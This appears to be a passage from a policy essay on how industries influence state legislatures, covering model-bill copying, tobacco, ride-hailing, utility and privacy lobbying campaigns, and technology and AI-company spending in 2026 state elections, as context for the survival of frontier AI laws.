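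*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), by Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray, studied copying between states. According to Squire's summary, it found that less professional legislatures were more likely to copy bills that other bodies had produced. This may help either supporters or opponents of strict AI regulation, because a legislature that lacks the staff to rewrite another state's law is more influenced by the first text available. It may adopt California's definitions and duties whole, including the parts that companies opposed, or a weaker law that another state passed after heavy lobbying.

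The largest count of bills copied from model legislation comes from *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. It compared nearly a million bills with a collection of model legislation and found more than 10,000, introduced over eight years, that were almost entirely copied. More than 2,100 of these became law. Industry groups and conservative groups each supplied roughly 4,000 of the copied bills, and liberal groups about 1,600.

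About 21 percent of the copied bills therefore passed. The average state legislature enacted about the same share in 2021, 644 of the 3,036 bills introduced, according to State Innovation Exchange. The periods and methods differ, but copied bills don't appear to have been unusually successful. The count shows that model bills are a common way to get a proposal introduced, but it is much weaker evidence that legislators pass them without examining them.

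The journalists could detect only copies of model bills they had found, so 10,000 is probably too low. The count is also more likely to include bills from groups such as ALEC, which circulate their models widely because they want many states to use them. It misses drafts that a company emails to one committee chair and amendments that a lobbyist suggests in a meeting, because neither leaves a published model to match.

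California's official bill analyses often name the outside group that proposed a bill, known there as its sponsor. The San Jose Mercury News found in 2010 that outside groups had sponsored 39 percent of the bills introduced in the 2007–08 session and 60 percent of those that became law. By those figures, a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to pass as other bills. Mary Kroeger, in *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), also found that bills from groups did better than others in California.

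Sponsors probably pick proposals that can pass and legislators who can pass them, so their help doesn't explain the whole difference. They include unions, cities and charities as well as companies. Still, the best-staffed state legislature in the country took most of its new laws in that session from outside groups, which is evidence against a simple link between staffing and independence.

### Whether thin staffing means industry control

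A shortage of staff would give industry control only if legislators depended on outside help, companies provided that help, and the legislature accepted the result without much change. There is good evidence that legislators depend on outside help, but whether companies provide it varies a great deal from bill to bill.

Companies have provided drafts of state bills, including privacy bills, but they are not the only source of expertise. Advocacy groups were the listed source of SB 53, and a conservative think tank worked on the Texas bill. State agencies also contribute. Squire, citing another study by Kroeger, reports that bureaucrats take a larger part in drafting where legislatures are less professional. Anthropic's support for stricter rules also suggests that technical advice from AI companies does not all favor the same policies.

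More staff could even bring more lobbying. Full-time legislatures considered an average of 5,373 bills in 2021, compared with 1,432 for part-time ones, so companies have more to watch and more to gain in full-time legislatures. Members with large staffs can also hold more meetings with lobbyists. Congress has the most staff of any American legislature and attracts the most lobbying. But populous states tend to have both large economies and large legislatures, so this pattern doesn't show that hiring staff causes lobbying. California's capacity and the industry's interest in California probably grew for some of the same reasons.

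Staff may matter most after a bill is introduced. An advocacy group can write a sophisticated first draft for a legislature with no experts, but it can't sit on the committee when a company proposes changes. Any member can see that raising a revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million will exempt some developers, but the effect of a technical amendment can be harder to spot. Suppose an amendment counts only the computing power used in a model's initial training and excludes later fine-tuning. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning would be covered under the old wording, which counts all 1.1 × 10^26, but not under the new wording. A member without a technical adviser might mistake the amendment for a clarification and vote for it.

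## How earlier industry campaigns in the states turned out

For decades, other industries have used campaign money, lobbyists and technical-looking amendments to fight state rules. Tobacco companies, ride-hailing companies, electric utilities and companies that collect personal data each did so in many states, and enough time has passed to see what they gained and how much of it they kept.

### Tobacco companies and local smoking rules

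Cities and counties began restricting smoking before most states did. Tobacco companies lost many of these local fights, partly because it was hard to mobilize against hundreds of scattered campaigns. They did better in state capitols, where they had well-connected lobbyists, so they asked legislatures to bar local governments from adopting stricter rules. The first such state law passed in 1985. By the end of 1999, 17 states pre-empted local rules on indoor smoking, up from 7 in 1990, and 22 pre-empted local rules on sales to minors, up from 1. Similarly, AI developers who can't win in every state now look to Congress.

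Tobacco companies' campaign contributions in California were modest. According to *Turning the Tide*, a history of the state's tobacco politics, the companies gave $615,145 to legislators and legislative candidates in 1997 and 1998, or about $5,000 for each of the 120 seats. Republicans received 81 percent of the money, although Democrats controlled both chambers.

In *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, Monardi and Glantz (1998) asked people who worked on tobacco policy to score how pro-industry legislators in several states were. Legislators who had received more tobacco money had more pro-industry scores, even after the researchers accounted for party, majority status and leadership posts. Companies also give to legislators who already agree with them, so the researchers estimated the effect of money on behavior and the effect of behavior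 on money together, and found both. Separating the two effects this way depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The scorers may also have rated legislators more harshly if they knew those legislators took tobacco money.

A similar pattern appears in a newer industry. In *Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021*, each additional $10,000 a legislator had received in earlier donations was associated with a 0.457 increase in support for the industry's positions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the donations came before the votes, they can't have been rewards for those votes, but the industry may have donated to legislators who were already likely to support it.

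Lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which are better evidence of what the companies intended. In a 1993 document, Philip Morris complained that politicians who opposed smoking had "felt no political pain" and argued that taking a stand "should always carry a price." The accompanying plan included messages, directed only at politicians, about independent expenditure campaigns. This is close to the threat that Chamon and Kaplan describe, although a plan doesn't prove that legislators were afraid.

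Many of the state laws that tobacco companies obtained lasted. Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues tracked these laws from 1999 to 2021 in *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025). In 1999, 16 states blocked localities from passing stricter rules on workplace smoking. Five repealed these laws between 2005 and 2008, and the other 11 still had them in 2021. Montana and Rhode Island adopted similar laws in 2005 but had ended them by 2009. After repeal, 27 localities in Illinois and 21 in Louisiana passed workplace smoking rules. Of the 19 state laws that blocked local rules on tobacco sales to minors, 18 were still in force in 2021.

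These figures make the industry look more successful than it was, because it kept many of its pre-emption laws but lost much of what it had wanted them to protect. California, Florida and Washington still have pre-emption laws, but all three also ban smoking in most workplaces statewide. Voters imposed the bans in Florida in 2002 and in Washington in 2005 through ballot measures. According to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law at the end of 2001. More than half have one now.

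The tobacco companies suffered their most expensive defeat outside the legislatures, when they agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The political scientist Derthick explains that state attorneys general brought these suits, and that many had broad discretion to act independently of the rest of their state's government. The companies' good relations with legislative committee chairs were therefore of little use.

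### Ride-hailing companies and Proposition 22

Uber and Lyft also went to the states to escape local rules, and they moved much faster than the tobacco companies had. By 2018 about 40 states had passed laws that overrode at least some local regulation of ride-hailing. In Austin, Texas, the companies first tried to win locally, spending more than $8 million in 2016 on a ballot measure to replace the city's fingerprint checks for drivers. They vastly outspent their opponents, but 56 percent of voters sided with the city. Both companies left Austin and returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules.

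In 2018, the California Supreme Court made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, and the next year the legislature wrote a version of the court's test into law with Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5). Under the law, Uber and Lyft drivers could become employees, with rights to a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. KQED's *Court Upholds Prop 22 in Big Win for Gig Firms* reports that the two companies failed to get an exemption and then threatened to write a ballot measure unless they could negotiate another deal.

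They carried out the threat in 2020 with Proposition 22, which kept drivers as contractors and gave them limited benefits. The companies spent more than $200 million on it, and 58 percent of voters approved it, according to CalMatters (2024). CBS News reported that labor unions spent about $20 million against it.

It is hard to say how much the spending contributed to the 58 percent vote. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points for ballot measures, and months of advertising on every channel could plausibly have added the 8 points that kept the companies from losing. But many voters also used these services and may have believed the warnings of higher prices and longer waits. In Austin, an even more lopsided spending advantage had not been enough to win.

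Proposition 22 has mostly survived in court. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court largely reversed that decision in 2023, and the state supreme court upheld the measure in 2024, as CalChamber's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22* (2024) describes. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) notes that the justices left a second constitutional challenge undecided. The legislature can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths vote, so it protects the companies much better than an ordinary statute would have.

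The companies have still had to make concessions since. California passed a law in 2025 that lets drivers unionize while remaining contractors, and the companies accepted it in a deal that also lowered their insurance costs. Massachusetts's highest court kept a measure like Proposition 22 off the 2022 ballot. Two years later, Uber and Lyft settled with the state's attorney general for $175 million and agreed to minimum pay of $32.50 an hour for time spent on rides.

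### Utilities and laws already in force

Tobacco and ride-hailing companies mostly tried to prevent rules or override local ones. Electric utilities have spent years trying to weaken state laws already in force, so their campaigns are the best test of whether an enacted law can survive. About 30 states adopted renewable standards, which require utilities to get a set share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar.

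The political scientist Leah Stokes studied the fights over clean energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio for *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). She argues that neither side can predict a new law's effects well. Opponents may let a bill pass and discover later how it harms them. The law's survival then depends largely on whether it has created companies and jobs strong enough to defend it against their counterattack.

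In 2008, Ohio almost unanimously passed clean energy standards that required 12.5 percent of electricity to come from renewable sources by the mid-2020s, along with yearly efficiency gains. In *Ohio Stumbles Toward the Past on Energy Policy*, written for a clean-energy trade group, Tolbert and Ford list what followed: two failed repeal attempts, a two-year freeze from 2014, and the country's most restrictive limits on where wind turbines could be built. PV Tech's *Fossil fuel and utility interests behind siege on Ohio's clean energy* cites a watchdog group that traced the freeze to utilities and fossil fuel companies. In 2016, Governor John Kasich vetoed a bill that would have extended the freeze.

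The next attack was House Bill 6, which Governor Mike DeWine signed in July 2019. According to Dickinson Wright's *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation*, the law required customers to pay $150 million a year to support two nuclear plants and to subsidize coal plants that several utilities owned. It also sharply cut the renewable standard, which would end after 2026, and ended the efficiency requirements after 2020. In E&E News' *Ohio rolls back RPS, boosts nuclear. Here's why it matters*, Stokes called it the most audacious reversal of clean energy policy in any state. The article also reported that some of the largest wind developers said the 2014 limits on turbines had already steered investment to neighboring states. Ohio therefore had fewer companies with a reason to resist House Bill 6.

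A year after the signing, federal agents arrested the speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder. Prosecutors said that the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates had paid about $60 million into a nonprofit that he secretly controlled. The money helped elect legislators who made him speaker. It also paid for advertising for the bill and for a campaign that kept a repeal referendum off the ballot. FirstEnergy admitted its part and agreed to pay $230 million. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a former state party chairman, of racketeering conspiracy, and Householder received a 20-year sentence.

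The sums involved were about 20 times what anyone could trace through public documents, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *HB 6 Repeal Would Address Only Part Ohio Actions Slow Renewables*. A researcher who relied on disclosed spending would have seen about $3 million and might have concluded that a modest sum had moved a billion-dollar bill. Hidden spending may be part of the answer to Tullock's puzzle about the missing money.

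Public anger led legislators to repeal only some of the law. They repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, before customers had paid any of it, but kept the coal subsidy. Signal Cleveland's *Political payback and a new Ohio energy bill* reports that Ohioans had paid $679 million toward the coal subsidy by the time a bill to end it was moving through the legislature in 2025. That bill became law, but it did not restore the renewable and efficiency standards, whose rollback had little to do with the bailout at the center of the scandal.

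Ohio was unusual, however, and most other states kept their standards. More than a dozen raised them, often several times. West Virginia repealed its standard in 2015, and Montana repealed one in 2021. Kansas made its standard voluntary in 2015, but the change had little immediate effect because utilities had already built or bought most of the wind power the law required. Bills to weaken or repeal the standards have been common since 2012, and nearly all have failed. If four of about 30 laws suffered a serious reversal, more than 85 percent avoided one over roughly two decades.

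Frontier AI laws have fewer natural defenders than renewable energy standards, because requiring companies to publish information doesn't create an industry with thousands of jobs. Illinois's audit requirement may come closest to creating one, since it will give auditing firms a commercial reason to defend the law.

### Personal data in California and Virginia

Consumer privacy is the closest precedent for AI because it involves many of the same companies, legislators and lobbyists. California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a real-estate developer, had spent about $3 million to qualify a stricter measure for the ballot, and legislators rushed the law through as a compromise so that he would withdraw the measure.

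Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) drew on hundreds of the company's internal documents. One from 2018 began, "We strongly prefer no regulation," and said Amazon would otherwise seek amendments to narrow any new requirements. A former employee recalled that the company regarded California's privacy law as a major failure. Amazon told Reuters that the story relied on early, incomplete drafts. In 2020, Amazon began letting customers nationwide request their data, although it could have limited that right to Californians.

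In November 2020 the voters who approved Proposition 22 also approved Proposition 24, Mactaggart's second measure. It created a dedicated privacy agency and allows the legislature to amend the privacy law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. Legislators who wanted to weaken the law would have to go back to the voters.

A former employee told Reuters that Amazon had by then shifted from mainly blocking bills to drafting acceptable ones for friendly legislatures. In Virginia, an Amazon lobbyist gave the text of a privacy bill to state senator David Marsden, who confirmed this to Reuters. The bill let companies keep using most of the data they collected and barred consumers from suing. Both chambers passed it within six weeks of its introduction in January 2021. Consumer advocates learned of it shortly before it passed. Amazon had raised its political donations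 in Virginia from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020.

Marsden called the law a compromise and pointed out that consumers had previously had no such rights. For technical questions he relied on an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that later organized a legislators' working group on AI. Amazon, which helped fund the forum, had recommended it to him. The expert said that the forum was independent and that Amazon was one of more than 200 donors.

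Virginia's law soon became a template. By April 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* had found bills in 14 states that used the same framework or a weaker one. Utah's bill began with language suggested by a corporate lawyer whose clients found California's rules burdensome, The Markup reported in 2022. *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), by the civil rights group Color of Change, counts 17 states with what it calls industry-drafted laws.

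Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, in *Laboratories of Capture*, a study for the advocacy group Issue One, collected lobbying disclosures from several of these fights:

| State and period | Reported lobbying | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2019 | Amazon $2.3 million, Microsoft just over $1 million | A bill that Microsoft promoted failed |
| Virginia, May 2019 to April 2021 | Amazon about $320,000 | Amazon's draft became law |
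| Connecticut, 2021–22 | Amazon, Google, Meta and two trade groups, about $513,000 together | A compromise close to Virginia's law passed |
| Alaska, 2022–23 session | Amazon, Meta and two trade groups, about $134,000 together | A stricter bill had died; no law passed |

Lobbying spending was highest where the industry's campaign failed. These totals generally cover everything a company lobbied about, so they are a poor measure of what it spent to influence a privacy law, but that amount can be very small. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, a group of companies from many industries, reported spending $4,055.50 in Connecticut. Its representative still negotiated the final wording of the privacy law with the sponsor, James Maroney, who now chairs the multistate working group on AI.

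Some legislators bargained harder. According to Color of Change, Montana senator Daniel Zolnikov found that lobbyists who wanted Utah's weaker model in his state were accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. Montana then passed a stronger law than the lobbyists had wanted. Maryland went further in 2024, limiting companies to the data they reasonably need to provide what a customer asks for and banning the sale of sensitive data.

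### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Unlike almost every other state privacy law, it lets individuals sue. Few companies noticed the law until the lawsuits began. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one of them.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every fingerprint scan counted as a separate violation. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year for four years makes 2,000 scans. At $1,000 for each negligent violation, damages would come to $2 million for that worker and $1 billion for 500 such workers. The court invited the legislature to clarify what damages it had intended.

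The legislature amended the law in 2024 so that each person can recover at most once, according to Amundsen Davis' *Seventh Circuit Ruling Curbs BIPA Damages for Illinois Businesses*. Under the amendment, the $1 billion in the example falls to $500,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases pending when the amendment passed.

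Companies thus won a very large reduction in liability, but only after 16 years, and the duty to get consent and the right to sue survived. The lawsuits had made the law effective, but they had also widened the opposition to it beyond technology companies like Facebook to businesses as different as White Castle and the Union Pacific railroad, which could also be sued by their employees or customers.

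No other state has copied the Illinois law in full, and removing the right to sue has been one of the industry's most consistent successes. An attorney general can still win large sums from companies. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. The state brought no cases for more than a decade, but in 2024 it obtained $1.4 billion from Meta. California and New York also leave the penalties in their frontier AI laws to the attorney general, so how much those laws deter developers will depend heavily on who holds that office.

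### Where the privacy laws stand in 2026

The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws rose from 20 to 24 in the first half of 2026, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined the list, which had not grown the year before.

Vermont needed two attempts to enact its privacy law. In 2024 the legislature passed a strong bill that let consumers sue, but the governor vetoed it and the Senate failed to override the veto. The legal scholar Solove argues in *State Consumer Privacy Laws Are Being Corrupted by Lobbying* that lobbyists then weakened the 2026 version so much that its original champion, Representative Monique Priestley, voted against it. Solove would give most state privacy laws a D or an F.

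Even so, the new Vermont law contains duties that Virginia's did not have in 2021. Consumers can challenge automated decisions about matters such as housing, and companies must disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Connecticut and Oregon have also tightened their older laws, with Oregon banning the sale of precise location data in 2025. Once a weak law passes, legislators can amend it, and so far most of the important amendments outside Illinois have added duties.

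Companies have meanwhile asked Congress for a single national rule. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill introduced in 2026, would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and would not let individuals sue, according to the IAPP's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*. *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the bill's standard weaker than the weakest state law. California's privacy agency also opposes the bill. ITIF's *2026 State of Privacy* argues, by contrast, that differing state laws confuse consumers and companies and become harder to replace as more states pass them.

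EPIC also warns Congress not to mistake the similarity of the state laws for agreement about what consumers need. The bill's drafters defend the lack of a right to sue partly by pointing out that most states don't have one either. A concession that a company wins from Virginia's legislature can therefore be used to argue for the same concession in Congress.

### Manufacturers and the right to repair

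Manufacturers of phones, tractors and cars have opposed laws that would require them to sell parts and share repair information with owners and independent shops. Legislators began introducing repair bills for consumer electronics in 2014, and manufacturers and their trade groups defeated nearly all of them until 2022.

New York then passed the first broad electronics repair law, although Governor Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it. The final version left out devices first sold before July 2023 and products sold only to businesses or governments. Minnesota and California passed stronger laws in 2023. Apple, a longtime opponent of such laws, supported California's bill and said it would provide the same parts and tools nationwide. In 2024 Oregon went further and restricted the use of software to block replacement parts, over Apple's objections. By 2025 legislators in all 50 states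 had introduced repair bills.

Carmakers lost a more expensive contest in Massachusetts in 2020, when 75 percent of voters approved a measure to give owners and independent repair shops access to data that cars transmit wirelessly. Each side spent about $25 million. The supporters' money came largely from auto-parts retailers, who stood to lose business if only dealers could read the data. The carmakers sued and delayed enforcement until 2023.

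Repair laws follow the many-states prediction quite closely. The industry won most of the individual contests but still ended up under rules it had opposed. Those victories still helped the manufacturers by giving them eight years without an electronics law.

### Why famous cases overstate success

People remember industry wins such as Proposition 22 and House Bill 6 better than losses such as the ballot measure in Austin and the failed attempts to repeal renewable standards. A reader who knows only the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often industries win.

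A bill's defeat can also be misleading evidence of an industry's influence, because most state bills fail and many of those an industry opposes would have failed anyway. In an internal document, Amazon's staff took credit for Illinois's 2017 veto of a bill on location tracking. The company had lobbied the governor's office, and the governor cited a loss of jobs, as Amazon's allies had. But he was a pro-business Republican who might have vetoed the bill without being asked. The staff also had to report to their superiors on whether they had met their goals, which gave them a reason to claim victories.

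In some studies, almost no outcome would count as a loss for the industry. *Laboratories of Capture* treats both the passage of Virginia's bill and the failure of Alaska's as industry successes, and it presents Washington's failed bill, which Microsoft wanted, as groundwork for Virginia's. Each of these readings is plausible on its own.

The known cases probably exaggerate how often industries win open fights and also omit many of the concessions they obtain in private. An amendment that nobody reports does not become a well-known case, and without a criminal investigation the public would have known about only a small part of the money behind House Bill 6.

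### What separated wins from losses

Public attention usually hurt the industries. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying contributions meals and gifts* quotes a 1992 Philip Morris document: "What we want is to be ignored." Virginia's privacy bill passed before its critics were ready, while California's was written under the threat of a public vote. But attention matters less to legislators in safe seats. After new district maps made California's legislative races less competitive, one observer told reporters that candidates with large leads worried less about bad publicity over tobacco money, according to California Healthline's *Tobacco Companies Have 'Regained Influence' Among California Lawmakers, Study Says*.

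Public attention also fades, so organized opponents with their own money matter more over time. Auto-parts retailers matched the carmakers' spending in Massachusetts and won easily. Wind developers defended renewable standards best in states where they already had a large business. California's unions had a tenth of the ride-hailing companies' budget and lost. Privacy advocates had little money in most states, and their one clear victory over the industry began with a rich real estate developer. On AI, Anthropic and other donors give supporters of regulation more money than privacy advocates ever had, but a few donors can change their minds more easily than an industry can.

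Ballot measures favored the side that wanted to keep things as they were. California voters rejected a 1994 measure from tobacco companies that would have overridden local smoking rules, and Austin voters rejected the one from Uber and Lyft. *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry* describes four measures on drug prices, three in California and one in Ohio, all of which failed. Drug companies spent heavily to defeat most of them but supported one, which would have created a voluntary discount program. Proposition 22 is therefore an exception among measures that industries wrote for themselves.

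Unlike California's privacy law and Proposition 22, the frontier AI laws aren't protected by a popular vote, so a later legislature can weaken them with an ordinary bill.

The last condition is whether one strict state is enough to change what companies do nationwide. Among the five most populous states, only California has a strict comprehensive privacy law. Texas has one on the Virginia model, Florida's applies mainly to a few very large companies, and New York and Pennsylvania have none. In the earlier five-state example, the industry would have won in four states and still faced the rule it opposed. In practice it escaped much of the rule, because a website can offer Californians rights that it denies to Texans. Amazon chose to extend one of those rights nationwide, and Apple chose to do the same with repair parts. But when a developer has to assess a model for catastrophic risk before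 releasing it in California, the assessment also covers the model Texans use, because it is the same one.

Outcomes across the states were also far from independent, because templates and national campaigns pushed many states the same way at about the same time. At least 17 privacy laws share a framework that companies promoted, about 40 states overrode local ride-hailing rules within a few years, and all seven states that ended workplace smoking pre-emption did so between 2005 and 2009. This pattern favors an industry that gets its text adopted first, as Amazon did with privacy, but on frontier AI California's text came first.

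## What technology money did in the 2026 state elections

California's text came first, but the legislators elected in 2026 can rewrite it. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the state's legislative races that year, and nearly all the Democrats they favored won. In races for Congress, AI and cryptocurrency committees lost most of the close contests they entered. Party, the choice of races and the other side's spending explain a good deal of the difference, though some of the results also support the idea that spending is more effective where voters pay less attention.

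### Who spent, and what they wanted

The main groups had different funders and different aims:

| Group | Main funders | Aim | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | $140 million network |
| Meta's state committees | Meta | State candidates friendly to AI | $65 million available |
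| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | Moderate Democrats and a few Republicans in the legislature | $17 million spent |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, Tim Draper | A "counterforce" to organized labor | $24 million spent |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million) and others | Stronger safeguards, with states free to regulate | $80 million raised by June |
| Guardrails Alliance | OpenAI employees past and present, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, others | Opposing Leading the Future | Under $1 million in its two best-known races |

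Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Larsen co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Draper is a venture capitalist.

Leading the Future and Public First each run one committee for Democratic races and one for Republican races, and they sometimes support the same candidate. In Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor. Jenkins reports that Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The two groups take opposite sides on pre-emption, so one of them misjudged his position.

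*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it appears to, because if Anthropic's money pays for lobbying, the nonprofit can use more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

Leading the Future followed a plan that the cryptocurrency industry had tried in 2024. That year, crypto committees led by a super PAC network called Fairshake spent $132.9 million on 67 congressional seats. They put $40.1 million into Ohio's Senate race, where Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost. They also spent about $10 million each on two Democrats who won Senate seats, so the industry had allies in both parties. These figures come from *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by Molly White, a technology writer who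 tracks such spending through federal filings.

After the 2024 election, Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat and advertised a 91 percent win rate. Both claims helped make the threat of future spending believable, as Chamon and Kaplan's model requires. But the win rate was weak evidence of what the money had done. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) reports that 82 percent of the candidates endorsed in the same election by Stand With Crypto, an allied advocacy group, already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

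### Nine new Democrats in California

Grow California and California Leads together made 30 percent of all independent expenditures in California's 2026 legislative races, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). By that figure, all groups spent about $137 million. At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats, many after defeating more progressive, union-backed candidates.

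The two committees looked for local officials with no connection to the technology industry. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026), a report for an advocacy group critical of technology donors, counts twelve candidates the committees backed in the June primary, eleven of whom advanced to November. In Senate District 10, which includes part of Silicon Valley, technology committees and investors spent $3.41 million on Scott Sakakihara, a Union City council member. He eliminated a consumer advocate and a San Jose council member in the primary and won the seat, according to *Silicon Valley PACs’ $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Holtzclaw, 2026).

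The same donors did badly in the race for governor. San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, had more than $13 million in direct contributions and $21 million in independent support, much of it from the technology industry. He won 3.5 percent of the primary vote, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026). Two days after the primary, Smith (2026) called Big Tech the night's clear loser in the Bloomberg column *Tech Bet Big on California*. That was fair for the top of the ballot, but the industry was already winning further down.

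### Assembly District 67

The most expensive example is Assembly District 67, an open seat covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April the labor leader Ada Briceño had the California Democratic Party's endorsement, and her campaign's polls put her well ahead of the next Democrat, Cerritos council member Mark Pulido. Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. A Republican finished first and Pulido second, which put them on the November ballot and eliminated Briceño.

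The California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* (2026) listed 87,167 votes on June 9, with ballots still coming in. Outside spending came to $106 per vote counted, or $407 for each of Pulido's 22,619 votes. The final figure per ballot is probably lower. Certified statewide turnout was 40.8 percent of registered voters (California Secretary of State, 2026). If the district matched that rate, about 108,000 people voted and outside spending came to $85 per voter. By comparison, independent spending in support of Mahan came to a little over $2 for each ballot cast in the state.

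Briceño is sure the money beat her, and the margin was small enough to make this plausible. Pulido led her by 2,292 votes in the June 9 count, so she would have finished ahead if 1,147 of his voters had chosen her. That is 1.3 percent of all votes, slightly less than the gain from mail in the primary experiment that Kalla and Broockman reported. The spending could have decided the race even at the high price of $8,000 per vote won.

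Pulido also had advantages that no committee paid for. He led 6,967 to 3,321 in the Los Angeles County part of the district, which includes his home city, Cerritos, according to the California Secretary of State. Briceño led 17,006 to 15,652 in the larger Orange County part, so his lead near home was bigger than his lead in the whole district. The evidence that Briceño was ahead in April comes from her own campaign, and campaigns are more likely to publicize favorable polls. I would still expect $9.2 million, against a small fraction of that on her side, to have changed more than 1,147 votes, but the result alone can't prove it.

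It is also unclear how much of this was AI money. Hews (2026) listed the main spenders in the district through May 29:

| Spender | Approximate amount | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Grow California | $3.2 million | Pulido |
| California Leads | $1.26 million | Pulido |
| Airbnb | $1 million | Pulido |
| Hotel owners | $900,000 | Pulido |
| Apartment owners and life sciences companies | $700,000 | Pulido |
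| California Chamber of Commerce | $325,000 | Pulido |
| Uber | $264,000 | Pulido |
| Casino interests | $548,000 | Briceño |
| Briceño's union, UNITE HERE Local 11 | $200,000 | Briceño |

Meta and Google, through California Leads, supplied about a seventh of the $9.2 million. Hotel owners had an obvious reason to oppose Briceño, the co-president of a hotel workers' union. Uber has spent years fighting unions over its drivers' employment status, and landlords and Airbnb have their own interests in state legislation. Even if no AI company existed, Briceño would probably still have faced a well-funded, though smaller, campaign.

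### Where technology money lost in California

Jackie Elward, a Rohnert Park council member with union backing, won Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million on another Democrat, a Marin County supervisor, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). Elward made that money a central issue of her campaign. Committees supporting her also received $1.575 million from their top donors, according to California's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC (2026).

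In Assembly District 68, centered on Santa Ana, California Leads spent more than $820,000 supporting council member David Penaloza, and Grow California spent more than $1.1 million on ads against fellow council member Jessie Lopez, a labor organizer. Lopez finished fewer than 1,000 votes behind Penaloza in the primary, and both Democrats advanced to the general election. By November, the top donors to committees supporting Lopez had given $2.455 million, and she won the seat.

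Both seats are safely Democratic, and in both an outside committee attacked or outspent the more progressive Democrat. Briceño faced the same kind of campaign, but she had less than $1 million supporting her and no second round in which her supporters could catch up. These three contests fit the earlier calculation that a dollar spent defending a candidate has more effect than an additional dollar spent attacking one, but they are too few to establish it. Elward and Lopez may also have been stronger candidates for their districts.

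### Illinois, Texas and the other states

In Illinois's March primaries, Making Our Tomorrow, a committee backed by Meta, spent about $750,000 on four state legislative races, and its candidates won one. American Future PAC, funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, spent more than $2.5 million on ten races, and its candidates won seven, as IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* reports. Meta's committee had a lower win rate because it backed fewer candidates. Both committees backed the same three losing candidates, and all their other candidates won.

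The betting companies also chose safer candidates. At least four of their seven winners were sitting legislators, who rarely lose primaries. The companies spent about $250,000 per race and Meta spent about $190,000, so the difference in win rates probably has more to do with which candidates each committee picked than with how well it advertised. But one of the three losing candidates that both committees backed, Representative Jamie Andrade, was also an incumbent.

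Illinois enacted its frontier AI law less than four months later. The legislators who passed it had won their seats in earlier elections, so Meta's poor results can't have directly changed the vote. At most, the results may have made them less afraid of displeasing the company.

Meta spent more in Texas, where a committee it backed put over $1.2 million into the March primaries, including the comptroller race and several legislative races, according to the Texas Tribune. Meta owns data centers in Texas, and legislators there were preparing to debate data centers in 2027, so the company's interest in the state went well beyond frontier AI rules.

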